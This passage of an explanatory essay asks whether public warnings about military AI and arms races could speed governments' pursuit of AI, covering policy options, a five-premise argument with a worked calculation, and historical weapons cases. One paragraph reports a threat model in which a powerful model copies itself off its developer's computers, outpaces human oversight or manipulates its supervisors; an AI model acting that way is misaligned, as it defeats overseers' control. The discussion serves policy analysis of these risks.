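# Could warning about military AI and an AI arms race speed up governments' pursuit of it?

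## What is being warned about and what governments could do in response

Warnings about military artificial intelligence (AI) are public claims that AI will make war more dangerous, that states will compete recklessly to obtain it, or that it will escape human control. Researchers and campaigners have made such claims since at least the early 2010s, and executives of companies that build AI now make them too. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that the heads of both companies called again on 30 November 2026 for tighter guardrails on advanced systems. Most people who give these warnings want governments to slow AI down, supervise it or agree on limits with other governments. But a government that hears that AI could decide a war might conclude that it needs the technology before its enemies get it. A warning backfires if it makes the danger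 it describes arrive sooner or in a worse form. To judge whether that happens, we need to be clear about which danger the warning describes and what a government can do in response.

### Three warnings

Writers often don't distinguish between the three warnings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an early essay on the subject, includes all three within a few pages. But the warnings rest on different assumptions, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

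The warning about weapons concerns machines that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The essay quotes Mark Gubrud, a physicist and critic of "killer robots", who feared that states would line up robotic forces against each other under software that nobody fully understood, and that sooner or later their luck would fail. Nothing in this warning requires AI to be very intelligent. A drone with mediocre software that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is dangerous enough, and so are two automated air defences that react to each other faster than any officer can step in. The worry has reached commercial contracts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to supply the US military but ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

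The warning about an AI arms race is that rival states will rush AI work, above all military work, because each fears that the other will get ahead. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, was the real danger because it would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. It also dismissed the idea of a robot uprising, so it clearly gave the warning about racing while rejecting the one about control. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly argues that competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and he thinks this is already visible among companies. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, disagrees about speed. She thinks the risky period is a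 long, murky one in which states misjudge each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it.

"Race" has no settled meaning. The editors of the collection did not impose one, and they point to an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China. An arms race is also different from a race narrative, the public claim that states are in a race for AI that one of them must win. Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world" fed such a narrative, and would have done so whether or not anyone was racing at the time.

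The warning about control concerns the AI itself, whoever owns it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, lists ways a sufficiently powerful model could cause a catastrophe even before its developers finish training it. It could copy itself out of the company's computers, speed up AI research until people could no longer follow it, or manipulate the staff who supervise it. She argues that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous whichever country built it. On this view, finishing first does not make a state safer, though someone who fears only a rival's weapons can consistently believe that it does.

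The remedies also differ. Someone worried about unreliable weapons can ask for a ban on certain weapons without restricting other AI. Someone worried about an arms race needs at least two governments to agree. Someone who fears losing control of AI wants research to slow down or stop, including in their own country, until the problem is solved.

### The vocabulary of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single system could draft a treaty, find the fault in a radar's software and plan an army's fuel supply as well as the professionals who now do those jobs. Definitions vary. Most definitions in the collection by Kreps and colleagues involve useful tasks, human-level performance or better, a wide range of subjects and some ability to act without supervision. Hastings-Woodhouse uses a much stricter definition,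 which requires AI to match or exceed people in *all* cognitive areas, not just most. A developer's claim to have built AGI could therefore be true under some definitions but not others.

Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability, such as a system that could work out in a week how to track submarines that the world's navies had failed to find for decades. But President Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, so an American official who used the term in late 2026 did not necessarily mean AI that surpasses humans.

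An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI systems do the work of improving AI. For example, a model might design a successor that is better at AI research, which then designs the next model faster. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The steps then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many steps follow. This acceleration is why people use the word "explosion". But if research problems get harder as fast as the AI gets better at solving them, every step takes 12 months and progress doesn't speed up. People who disagree about intelligence explosions largely disagree about which of these patterns is closer to the truth.

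The process behind an intelligence explosion is called recursive self-improvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, explain it as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. This definition is hard to apply. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguishes a bounded improvement, such as a program making one piece of training software run faster, from an improvement to the process that generates further improvements. He asks whether a coding agent that runs experiments and picks the best results already counts as the second kind, and he doubts that a ban would prohibit anything definite until someone settles that. Lorica puts low odds on an AI catastrophe, but people far more worried than he is would face the same difficulty.

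A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overpower all rivals. For example, a state might use AI to find and disable every enemy nuclear weapon before anyone could order retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like this and calls advanced AI "an utterly decisive military technology" in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report about Chinese espionage against AI companies, states more cautiously that superintelligence could bring "an unmatched strategic advantage" to whoever builds and controls it.

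James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such claims probably go too far. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, keep its computers off outside networks or find other means of delivery. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a rival that still had nuclear weapons. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was close to being able to launch a disarming strike might still attack to prevent it.

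In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. If one country trains AI to find holes in its own networks, its neighbour may see a tool for breaking into other countries' networks and build one too. AI seems especially prone to this. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, observe that its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which use a state intends. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the US National Security Agency, which has both defensive and offensive duties, used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The defensive side of that work would hardly reassure Chinese officials.

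### What a government could do

In late 2026, private companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In the United States these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and private or partly private firms do the same in China. Governments buy the models and, to a modest extent, review them. The Associated Press reported that the US centre that assesses new models receives $10 million a year. A state that wanted to take over their development would have to deal with the companies that own the models and employ the people who know how to make them.

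Two terms help sort the possible responses. State pursuit is any government effort to get advanced AI sooner, by funding, buying, directing or building it. State takeover is government control over the development of advanced AI, from binding direction of private laboratories to ownership.

| Response | What the government does | State pursuit? | State takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the warning | Leaves policy as it was | No | No |
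| Regulating | Sets safety, reporting or audit rules | No | No, unless officials decide what companies may build |
| Negotiating with rivals | Seeks shared limits and inspections | No | No |
| Buying and funding | Pays for models, research or computing | Yes | No |
| Directing private laboratories | Gives companies binding orders about their models | Only if the orders aim at speed | Yes |
| Part-ownership | Takes shares in companies | Only if it uses the stake to speed up work | Only if the shares bring control |
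| Full state ownership | Nationalises companies | Only if it then speeds up work | Yes |
| Secret state project | Builds advanced AI itself, under secrecy | Yes, in its usual form | Yes for the project; for the industry only if it absorbs or blocks private developers |

A government that ignores a warning and changes nothing still keeps buying whatever AI it was buying before. Regulation can be quite demanding without amounting to control, because companies still choose their own research. Tam's *United States* describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

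As government control increases, it may be hard to tell when regulation becomes takeover. The US government's 2026 arrangement for seeing models before release is voluntary, but Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that companies may find it close to mandatory in practice because refusal could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages. Officials would first demand information about models, then claim a say over certain training runs and releases, and later bring laboratories into classified development. They would consider nationalisation only if those measures failed or a crisis struck.

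Negotiation could take several forms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes two of its models from nuclear policy: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The main difficulty is inspection. Vaynman and Volpe argue that checking compliance for AI would expose each side's military and economic secrets, and they would settle for a "cartel" of leading states and companies that keeps military systems visibly distinct from civilian ones. The record of arms control also gives some reason for caution. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Ted Greenwood's 1986 judgement that no agreement had ever stopped a technical change that the United States both wanted and was able to make.

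A government can pursue AI without taking it over, as the US military did when it brought Claude into classified systems while Anthropic remained a private company. A government can also take over AI without pursuing it, though this is less familiar. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards as a step towards licensing. The order was binding and did not speed up anyone's work on AI, but it covered release and not research, so it was at most a weak form of takeover.

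Governments could also take ownership of AI companies for reasons unrelated to rivals. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors gave up on them, so that the public would keep the benefit. Prominent figures have backed smaller stakes. According to a report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the government hold five per cent of each leading AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to collect shares through a tax, according to Fortune (2026). A five per cent holding would normally give the state a share of the profits but very little say over research.

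In China, by contrast, the government has control over AI companies but little ownership of them. It can influence them through data rules, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, a method the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Seizing a leading laboratory might drive away the engineers who made it valuable.

Most people who speak of a Manhattan Project for AI mean a secret state project, like the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear technology was under government control from the beginning, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, while frontier AI was developed by companies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China nevertheless recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, which would be both pursuit and takeover. The project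 that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would also be government-owned, but with more safeguards. A board of technical experts could refuse permission to train a new model, staff could trigger an emergency pause, and leaders could abandon rapid development if they found they could not make it safe.

A state project could build on existing AI companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses three options: nationalising existing developers, setting up an independent government effort, or forming a partnership with private companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes such a partnership, led by the United States and open to its allies. Governments would not need to forbid private training runs. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else, and private developers would join it.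 The number of frontier projects might then fall from about four to one.

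## The argument that warnings could backfire

Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay of December 2013, wanted more people to support international cooperation on AI. When he mentioned AI arms races to a friend, the friend objected that if the idea became widely known, governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, leaving researchers less time to make AI safe. Tomasik gave this objection its own section in the essay, and that section seems to be the first lengthy account of the argument.

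### From West Point to Pause AI

Tomasik treated the problem as an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Powerful AI was already a familiar idea, so the danger lay mostly in drawing officials' attention to it, which makes this an attention hazard. He also raised the unilateralist's curse. If twenty researchers know of a dangerous idea and nineteen keep quiet, the one most optimistic about publishing can still publish it, and the others' caution achieves nothing. If open discussion proved too dangerous, Tomasik suggested, people could promote cooperation between countries without giving AI as the reason. He still judged that speaking openly was not too risky, partly because films had already made the basic idea famous.

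For support he quoted a footnote in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). Chalmers had argued that human-level AI would probably lead to AI far beyond that level unless something got in the way, and he thought the most likely obstacle was that people would choose not to build it or would stop others from doing so. In the footnote, he described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where someone asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent such AI because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race once people had recognized the consequences. By the same reasoning, American officials would see risks in their own advanced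 AI but far greater ones in China's.

A footnote about one conversation is weak evidence. Chalmers doesn't record how many people took part, and cadets don't set national policy. They predicted that the United States would decline to stop AI, but not that it would fund or build it. The arms race was Chalmers's own extrapolation. The comparison between American and Chinese AI assumes that whoever builds the AI can control it. Still, the conversation shows that people with military training could hear about the danger, take it seriously and expect their government to let the work continue.

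Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, wrote that fear of the risks might lead people to restrict and slow AI, but that the prospect of an overwhelming military advantage gave states a reason to do the opposite. By 2022 at least one serving officer had studied the subject in some depth. Kyle Hopkins, a US Army major, wrote his master's thesis at the army's staff college on superintelligence as a "military revolution" (Hopkins (2022), in *Singularity Race*).

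In 2017 a contributor to an online forum on AI risk thought that ridicule might delay an arms race. As long as people associated AGI with the Terminator films, they would find it silly. Once they saw it as something that would let its first owner take over the world, an arms race would come sooner. The contributor wasn't sure of this, and the replies were sceptical. One person pointed out that campaigners were trying to spread awareness of the risk, not the capability, and asked how anyone knew that awareness among political leaders would produce a race rather than cooperation. Another doubted that the forum's members could change public opinion about AI at all.

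*How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, a later post, applied the argument to campaigners who want governments to halt the most advanced AI. Its author observed that the same warning convinces some people that AI is too dangerous for anyone to build and others that it is so powerful that they had better build it themselves. In the author's view, the early warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on the danger, had both effects, and the few people who drew the second conclusion started today's race between companies. A commenter went further and said that those warnings contributed directly to the founding and first funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The author did not think the early warnings had done more harm than good, because they also created the field of AI safety research. But the author worried more about how politicians would respond,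 believing that most governments have more power to do harm than good, and gave Pause AI advocacy about even odds of doing more good than harm.

Several related arguments hold that AI safety campaigns could backfire, but not by leading a government that believes the warnings to build AI faster. *Explaining the Joke* lists some of them, such as the fear that a premature call for a pause will use up political capital or make safety campaigns look alarmist. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that campaigners who lobby for AI rules while hiding their concern about human extinction may do serious damage. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, worried that publicity would bring premature regulation, turn AI researchers against the subject and perhaps drive research underground or abroad (Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial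 Intelligence*). Its fear was closer to the reverse of an arms race, that officials who believed the warnings would restrain AI too early.

### Five premises

Tomasik's friend needed only a sentence or two to make the point. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Warnings make officials notice or believe something about AI that they would otherwise have missed for some time.
2. Officials who believe it choose to pursue AI rather than restrain it.
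3. They are able to act on that choice.
4. Their action brings dangerous AI sooner or makes it less safe.
5. This loss outweighs whatever the warnings gain.

All five have to hold, so an opponent needs to defeat only one.

A warning can change an official's mind (premise 1) only if the official doesn't already hold the belief and wouldn't soon reach it another way, such as through a popular product or an intelligence report. If a minister would have started focusing on AI in November anyway, a warning in May adds only six months of attention. The founder of the campaign group PauseAI made a similar point in reply to the post. He would have liked to keep the idea that AI can be very powerful from spreading, but he thought that ChatGPT and billions of dollars of investment had already spread it. Another reader answered that attention is a matter of degree, and that officials with many other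 concerns could still give AI less of it.

Officials still had more to learn after ChatGPT appeared. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus (who has also described them under the name Akash) held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Before the meetings, Orpheus asked other people who worked on AI governance for advice and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer about anything. This suggests that few specialists were briefing these offices, but it doesn't show what the staffers already believed.

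Premise 2 concerns what officials do once they notice. Dewey, in *Potential risks from advanced AI*, thinks that arms races or even pre-emptive conflict could follow when influential actors realise that AI may redistribute power between countries. How officials respond depends largely on how much of a warning they accept. A warning about superintelligence normally contains two claims, that it would be very powerful and that its makers might lose control of it. An official who accepts only the claim about power has an obvious reason to want superintelligence.

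An official who accepts both claims is in a harder position. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs that might make the United States race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these same beliefs make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy at home. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it doubts the other will. It would be a prisoner's dilemma if each state did better by racing whatever the other did. If Katzke and Futerman are right, officials who understood the whole warning would look for an agreement they could trust. The people at West Point understood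 the risk but do not seem to have considered such an agreement.

The counter-argument about motive is that premise 2 is false, because even officials who believe everything campaigners tell them may not want to race. They may be frightened of the technology, or they may have an election to win and prefer to leave AI to the companies. Premise 2 requires governments to do more than decline to restrain AI, since a government that hears the warning and does nothing hasn't sped anything up. One reader of the Pause AI post thought campaigners could also influence the choice by explaining what kind of power AI offers. Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy, but an engineered pandemic virus can't deter anyone and kills indiscriminately, so a government has little reason to want one. If officials thought superintelligence was more like the virus, they would be less tempted to build it.

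The counter-argument about expertise is that premise 3 is false, because a government might badly want superintelligence and still have no idea how to get it. Another reader of the post guessed that governments had not tried to train leading models for military purposes because they knew they could not keep up with the private sector. Tomasik, by contrast, thought that the US government was generally slow and incompetent with computers, but that the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were at the cutting edge. He wrote that unless the military was already secretly ahead, it would at some point confiscate the leading project from a company such as Google or Facebook.

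A government needs rare skills to run an AI laboratory but mainly needs money to pay one to work faster, so the objection about expertise is stronger against state takeover than against buying and funding. The objection also applies, at least in part, to restraint. If officials could neither speed AI up nor slow it down, warnings could not backfire, but they could not lead to restraint either.

Pursuit must then make matters worse (premise 4), either by bringing dangerous AI forward or by making it less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which each team has an incentive to finish first, even at the expense of safety. Chalmers similarly thought that competition, including military competition, might lead developers to ignore constraints on AI design. The effect on speed is less clear. Tomasik noted that rival teams that stop sharing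 knowledge about controlling AI also stop sharing knowledge about making it more capable, and he couldn't say which effect would be larger. A state project might also take engineers and chips from private ones, slowing all of them. And a race between governments has to be compared with what would happen without it. Tomasik thought it could easily be better than a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to agree on anything.

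Finally, the argument depends on how the loss compares with the gains (premise 5). A warning that pushes one government into a race may persuade another to negotiate, or bring talented people into safety research. PauseAI's founder cited polls in which more than 70% of people wanted to slow AI down, and he credited public advocacy. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and a poll can't show what caused the opinions it records. Tomasik guessed that wrongly speaking out and wrongly keeping quiet would do roughly equal harm. If so, fairly small changes in the other premises could decide whether warnings help.

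### A calculation with invented numbers

Some invented numbers show how the premises fit together. Suppose that a warning has a 10% chance of convincing one country's officials that AI will be enormously powerful. Convinced officials pursue it with probability 60%, which brings dangerous AI forward by 12 months. Otherwise they restrain it, which delays it by 24 months. If the warning fails to convince them, nothing changes. The average effect is then

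0.10 × (0.40 × 24 − 0.60 × 12) = 0.10 × (9.6 − 7.2) = 0.24 months of delay,

or about a week. The warning helps slightly, even though convinced officials are more likely to pursue AI than to restrain it, because restraint moves the date twice as far as pursuit does.

If *q* is the chance that convinced officials choose pursuit, the part in brackets is 24(1 − *q*) − 12*q*, or 24 − 36*q*. This is zero when *q* is two-thirds. On average, the warning delays dangerous AI if *q* is lower than that and brings it forward if *q* is higher.

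| Chance that convinced officials pursue AI | Average delay if the warning has a 10% chance of convincing them | Average delay if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.96 months | 4.8 months |
| 60% | 0.24 months | 1.2 months |
| Two-thirds | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.48 months (AI arrives sooner) | −2.4 months (AI arrives sooner) |

The chance of convincing officials affects how large the result is, but not whether it is good or bad. It multiplies everything in the brackets, because both harm and benefit occur only if officials believe the warning. Raising it from 10% to 50% makes a good result five times better and a bad one five times worse. If officials rarely listen, warnings matter little, but they could still do harm. If officials who believe a warning are likely to respond by pursuing military AI, more persuasive warnings do more damage.

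The two probabilities may not be independent. A speech about how AI will decide the next war might convince more officials than a paper about software reliability, but also leave a larger share of those it convinces eager to get AI first. Suppose the speech raises the chance of convincing officials to 20% and the chance of pursuit to 75%. The result is 0.20 × (6 − 9), so dangerous AI arrives 0.6 months sooner instead of slightly later.

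Officials who pursue AI may lack the expertise to speed it up. If they succeed only half the time, the average advance falls from 12 months to 6. The warning then causes an average delay of 0.6 months, and it does harm only if the chance of pursuit exceeds 80%. But if officials are just as likely to fail at restraint, the average delay from restraint also halves, and the threshold returns to two-thirds.

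The calculation measures only time, not safety. It would count a government takeover as harmless if the government removed a project's safety checks without speeding the project up. A 24-month delay also does little good if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

The sum also covers only one country. If that country starts to race, its rivals may do the same, and dangerous AI could arrive much more than 12 months early. On the other hand, two governments that both believed the warning might agree on a treaty, which could delay AI for longer than either could alone. The sum doesn't apply to a country that was already racing before it heard the warning, because the warning can hardly push that country into a race but might make it more careful.

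Private developers are missing too. Tomasik expected them to hurry if governments began to take AI arms races seriously, though he also thought governments might then impose moratoria on these developers. Either response could have a larger effect than anything the government did with its own laboratories.

The calculation also assumes that restraint lasts. Flynn (2017) wrote that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, an essay he has since marked as no longer endorsed. Officials who hold AI back can later change their minds, but once they have begun to race, their rivals may keep them from withdrawing. If restraint achieved its 24-month delay only half the time, and pursuit always brought AI forward by 12 months, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to 50%, and the warning in the original example, with its 60% chance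 of pursuit, would do harm on balance.

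## Historical cases of warnings that drew attention to a weapon

Soldiers, terrorists and physicists have occasionally written down why they pursued a weapon, and their accounts give some evidence on the first premise, that warnings make people notice what they would otherwise have missed. People who argue that warnings backfire tend to cite the same few stories, most of which are less well supported than they seem.

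### Pointing at something already known

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the risks of spreading true information partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because someone could use the details directly. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without details. For example, a person who knows enough physics may need only the idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb to work out the rest.

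In an attention hazard, the idea is already public, but the speaker signals that it deserves a closer look than other possibilities. This can happen without revealing a secret or teaching a method. Bostrom explains that anyone who wants to do harm must search through a huge number of options. A group that could look into twenty kinds of weapon may have the money to try only two, and if its enemy keeps announcing which weapon it fears most, the group has much less searching to do. Each further discussion can make an idea more prominent, so Bostrom rejects the excuse that an idea is harmless to discuss because it is already in print.

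*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) contains a small example of the difference between a data hazard and an attention hazard. Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, describes a scientific paper in which American government researchers explained how to produce anthrax as a dry powder and spread it through the air. Publishing the method created a data hazard. Leitenberg left the reference out of his footnotes so as not to help anyone find the paper. Since it was already public, he was guarding against an attention hazard.

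Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. Several famous warnings about weapons were partly or wholly false, and a false warning can also lead a government to start building weapons.

### Al-Qaeda and the enemy's fears

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, whom an American air strike had killed that November. The files included a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had sent to Atif on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons could be made simply from easily available materials.

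He didn't name the enemy's spokesmen. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest he may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

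Al-Qaeda's ruling council approved a programme on 7 May 1999, three weeks after the message, according to a chronology in the Long War Journal (2005). The starting budget was between $2,000 and $4,000. Zawahiri used a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who travelled to Europe but failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. He worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Leitenberg calls the effort incompetent and says it had barely advanced beyond speculation. American officials took it more seriously, and the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* reported that materials found in Afghanistan showed the group was only a few years from an anthrax weapon.

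Leitenberg believes that overheated American talk about bioterrorism "specifically provoked" the programme. Zawahiri's message is unusually good evidence for this because he was writing privately to a colleague, not trying to impress the public. But he was also trying to get a project started, which gave him a reason to tell his colleagues that the enemy had understood these weapons first. The Long War Journal describes him lamenting how slow the organisation had been to recognise them.

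The dates raise more doubt about whether warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons. Leitenberg himself puts the start of the group's anthrax effort in 1997, and another article from the Combating Terrorism Center says the group stepped up its chemical and biological work after it moved to Afghanistan in 1996. Abu Khabab, whom al-Qaeda chose to run the new programme, had already been working on such weapons, either alone or for Egyptian Islamic Jihad, Zawahiri's own organisation. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a longstanding ambition, and bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. Few other documents could settle the matter, since the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the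 U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* observes that public sources contain almost nothing about the group's internal discussions.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Al-Qaeda already wanted mass-casualty weapons, and American fear seems to have made biological weapons a higher priority for it. That is roughly what Bostrom's explanation predicts, and it is a smaller effect than creating the ambition. The warning also overstated how easy the weapons were to make. Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and legal protection, yet the only anthrax it acquired was a harmless vaccine strain.

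Leitenberg's article also contains some evidence against his conclusion. Warnings about bioterrorism grew much louder after anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the US government authorised $57 billion for biological defence. Yet he found no public sign that any other international terrorist group had begun work on biological weapons by the time he wrote. He also thinks the number of state programmes had been roughly flat for decades while officials kept saying it was rising. If alarm reliably created interest, those years should have produced more programmes.

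### Shiro Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibited the use in war of poison gas and, at Poland's urging, of bacteria. According to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, the Japanese army doctor Shiro Ishii believed that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw could help a country that wanted to expand. He toured Europe from 1928 to gather research. In 1936 the army gave his group official status, and it later became notorious as Unit 731. Its complex near the Chinese city of Harbin grew to about 3,000 staff, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, and in 1939 the unit contaminated a river with cholera and other germs to slow the Soviet army.

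The atrocities are well documented, but Ishii's reasoning is not. Pacific Atrocities Education is a teaching organisation, but Sheldon Harris, a historian of the period, tells a similar story in *Factories of Death* (1994), in which a colleague's report on the Geneva conference caught Ishii's interest. When American investigators questioned him in 1946, Ishii said instead that Japan had feared Soviet germ attacks, though he had an obvious interest in calling the work defensive. He could also have learned about biological warfare without the diplomats, because German agents had infected enemy horses during the First World War.

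If the story is true, the treaty's wording made matters worse. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling these weapons, so Ishii could have prepared for germ warfare even under a government that fully accepted the treaty. Japan had not even ratified it, as the editorial *Chemical and biological weapons* notes. But Zanders also credits the Protocol with making such warfare illegitimate and so preparing the way for complete bans decades later. A fair assessment of the warning would have to count those bans as well as Unit 731.

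### Three letters about uranium

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with another physicist, Leo Szilard. They warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They asked Roosevelt to secure supplies of ore and help physicists speed up their experiments, not to show restraint, and they got the kind of response they wanted. The letter still shows that a warning can draw a government's attention to a possible weapon.

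Very little happened at first. Roosevelt set up a committee, which obtained $6,000 for research in early 1940. In *The New World* (1962), the official history, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson give much more weight to a British report of 1941, which concluded that a bomb could be built in time to matter in the war. That report grew out of a calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, that a bomb would need kilograms of a rare form of uranium rather than tons of the ordinary kind. Einstein and Szilard had mainly drawn attention to a possibility, whereas Frisch and Peierls came closer to revealing a method by explaining roughly how a bomb could work. That explanation seems to have done more to start the Manhattan Project.

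Germany had received a similar letter first. In April 1939 two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, told the War Ministry that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far stronger than any in use, and that the first country to have it would gain an unsurpassable advantage. The German army started a uranium project that year. By early 1942 it had decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research, as the historian Mark Walker describes in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). The German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Much the same warning that led to a bomb in the United States led to only a modest research effort in Germany.

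In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies into Europe found evidence that Germany had no bomb. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and it continued. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. He and Szilard had been right about the physics, but the fear of a German bomb that made their letter urgent proved mistaken. Bostrom describes more generally how a country that is already well ahead can harm itself by rushing to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have, because knowledge leaks and the enemies catch up.

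In the Soviet Union, the lack of public discussion attracted notice. In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, searched the foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to his work. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger. He found that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. They had agreed, partly at Szilard's urging, to keep their results from Germany. Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to call for a Soviet one.

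Bostrom remarks that someone who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, as Flyorov did. His effect on policy is harder to establish. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Soviet spies in Britain had reported on the British bomb project in autumn 1941, months before Flyorov's letter. Sergei Kaftanov, an official in charge of wartime science, later recalled that the letter had influenced him, but there is no firm evidence that Stalin read it. The Soviet leadership ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, on a small scale. Stalin already had the letters and the spies' reports, but he began an all-out effort only in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and shown that the weapon worked.

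### The missile gap

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a committee of outside experts warned President Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon leave the United States dangerously exposed. The press quickly learned of the committee's conclusions. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Politicians and columnists spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy raised it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

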